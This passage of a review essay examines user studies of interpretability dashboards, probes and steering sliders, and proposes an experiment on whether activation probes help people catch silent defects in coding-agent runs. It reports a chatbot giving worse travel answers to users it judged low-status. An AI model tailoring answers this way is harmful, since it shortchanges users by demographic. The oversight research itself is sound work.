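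Average trust at the end of the session was 5.60 out of 7 with the sunburst and 5.13 without it (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence for Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the display increased trust. The sunburst group had started with slightly higher trust, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.44). The final trust rating was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons with a p-value below 0.05.

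Even a clear increase in trust wouldn't be a benefit by itself. Suppose the booking agent chooses the right time in 80 of 100 runs, and its user can accept or reject each booking.

| How the user decides | Right bookings accepted | Wrong bookings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% of all bookings | 56 | 14 |
| Trusts the agent more and accepts 90% of all bookings | 72 | 18 |
| Judges better and accepts 90% of right bookings and 30% of wrong ones | 72 | 6 |

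A user who trusts the agent more makes fewer unnecessary rejections but accepts more mistakes. Better judgement also reduces unnecessary rejections, without letting more mistakes through. A questionnaire that measures only the user's trust in the agent can't distinguish the last two rows.

Karny and colleagues cite earlier work in which even unfaithful explanations made people trust an AI system more. In the *Neural Transparency* study, the sunburst display could have made people more comfortable simply because it looked scientific. A display should lower trust when the model is doing badly, so a fair test has to include bad models or bad runs.

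### TalkTuner

Trust rose in some cases and fell in others in a study of TalkTuner, a chat dashboard that shows users what the model appears to assume about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open model, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024).

The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user belonged to a known group, then trained two kinds of linear probe on them. For the reading probes, the software adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and classifies the activation at the final token of that sentence. The control probes use the activation at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to respond to the request.

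The reading probes were slightly more accurate than the control probes (94% to 98%, compared with 91% to 96%), but the control probes were better for steering. This is an early example of a more accurate probe being less effective at changing a model's behaviour. To test steering, the researchers added each probe's direction to the activations while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers was meant for which kind of user, and was right for 93% to 100% of questions with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes.

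The dashboard shows each guess about the user with a confidence level that updates during the chat. If it wrongly shows a male user as female, he can pin "male" at 100%, and the software steers the activations and regenerates the answer. He can also pin a false value to see how the model would answer someone else. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the model answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

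Nineteen people tried the plain chatbot, the dashboard without controls and the dashboard with controls while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes' guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Checking against participants' own reports instead of the display is an advantage over the MIT study, but these figures measure the accuracy of the probes, not of the people using them.

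Nearly half the participants noticed biased answers, often by changing the pinned values. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting his status to low. A woman got better answers when she pinned "male", and trusted the chatbot less as a result. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the model's guesses about them were right.

That is closer to what a good tool should do, because people had a reason to change their minds. But Chen, Wu and colleagues relied mainly on interviews to study trust, and most participants were students or researchers with science or technology backgrounds. They also didn't measure how many biased answers people would have found by telling the plain chatbot that they were someone else. The clearest statistical result was that people preferred the dashboard to the plain chatbot.

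Controls may also help people get the answers they want. In an exploratory study, *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared ordinary prompting with interfaces that set the steering strength from users' choices or messages, and found that the steered outputs matched users' preferences. But users who get answers they like don't necessarily become better at spotting an agent's mistakes.

### Tests with practitioners and students

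Few studies have tested whether people can use steering to find and fix a fault. For *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first task, words placed on an image made CLIP choose the wrong label. In the second, changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman made CLIP choose a lower-status job.

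The participants first saw which sparse autoencoder features contributed most to the wrong answer. They then got a slider that multiplies a feature's strength:

$$a' = a(1 + m)$$

Setting *m* to −1 removes the feature, 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 doubles its strength. A strength of 3.3 would become 0, 3.3 or 6.6.

All eight people corrected the wrong answers in both tasks, usually by removing a suspicious feature. Six based their trust in the explanations on how the model responded to their changes. Before they had the slider, those who strongly trusted the explanations did so because they found them plausible. Testing a guess is a better reason to trust it than finding it plausible, but everyone got the slider second, so practice may explain part of the change.

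The perfect success rate is weak evidence of how useful the tool would be on a hard problem, because the tool showed the true label, the faults were visible in the images, and a "fix" meant changing the answer for one image. One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth try without recognising the problem or the responsible feature. Another strengthened features for bananas until the model answered "banana", which puts the answer into the model much as the edit to the reversed number did in *InTraVisTo*. Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did.

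Labarta and colleagues also describe an earlier, much larger study of steered text with 190 participants. It measured whether readers noticed the intended emotion and could still understand the text, not whether steering helped them do anything.

Two studies tested tools for language models with students. In one, *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), 12 computer science students used a visual tool to search for features in Gemma 2 2B. They spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 on a concept of their choice. Their average ratings were between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on every question, including whether the tool was easy to use and whether its steering view showed a feature's effects. The study didn't compare the tool with another, such as Neuronpedia, and it reported ratings and interviews instead of success rates. It therefore shows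 that the students liked the tool, but not that the tool helped them find the right feature.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) measured how well people understood ELIA's analyses. ELIA shows three kinds of analysis, including circuit graphs, and uses a language model to explain each chart in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis. Novices got 95% right, people with intermediate experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%.

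Experience had no significant correlation with the scores (0.30, p = 0.23), and Eidt and Feldhus suggest that this is because the explanations narrowed the gap between novices and experts. But with 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and nearly everyone got nearly everything right, which left little gap to detect. They also didn't test a version without the explanations, so the scores may have been high because the questions were easy. Participants often relied on the person running the session for context, which they wouldn't have when using the tool on their own.

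Understanding an explanation helps only if the explanation is true. ELIA checks its explanations against the underlying data, and for one type of chart, 9 of 68 claims failed. A student could answer every question about such a chart correctly and still learn something false about the model.

### Testing people who oversee an agent

None of these studies tested people overseeing an agent on a multi-step task when they could see readings of its activations or steer it, and no other published study appears to have done so. Users of AgentStepper and Atlas reviewed agents' runs, but they had only text and other visible records.

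A text-only study is a good starting point for the missing experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes visibly failed those checks. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

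Silent defects are where internal readings would be most valuable, so the new experiment should include them along with correct runs and visible failures. The researchers could record 12 runs of an open model, four of them with silent defects, and randomly assign participants to four displays:

| Display | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A good transcript viewer | How well people do from the text alone |
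| The viewer with warnings from a model that reads the transcript | Whether any warning helps |
| The viewer with probe scores | Whether internal readings help |
| The viewer with probe scores taken from other runs | Whether a chart helps just by making people look more carefully |

The probe and the text-reading model should have the same training examples. The researchers should tell everyone that scores may be wrong. They should also include some runs in which the real probe is wrong, because users need to know when to ignore it.

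Participants would estimate the probability that each run had succeeded, then accept or reject it. Hidden tests of the finished work would determine whether it had, so nobody could score well merely by reading the display. The researchers would count rejected good runs as well as accepted bad ones, and ask separately how much participants liked and trusted the tool. They should also measure how well the probe alone, with a fixed threshold, separates good runs from bad ones. If people using the probe do no better, software could make the decision without them.

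This experiment needn't be much larger than existing ones. Suppose people catch 50% of the silent defects from the transcript and 65% with probe scores. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level would require about 170 independent judgements of defective runs per display. Judgements by the same person are usually somewhat alike, so with four per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises to about 220 judgements per display. That would take 55 people per display, or 220 people in all, compared with 246 in the MIT study. At five minutes per run, each person would need an hour.

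A second part should test decisions people make during a run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that these developers set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. An experiment that used only finished runs would miss most of this.

In the second part, participants would watch a run in a sandbox and could let it continue, stop it, insert a message or steer it. One group could insert messages but not steer, to show whether steering adds anything. After each decision, software would run perhaps ten branches with the participant's change and ten without it. The difference in success rates would measure the effect of the decision better than a single run, and would also show when a participant had damaged a run that was going well.
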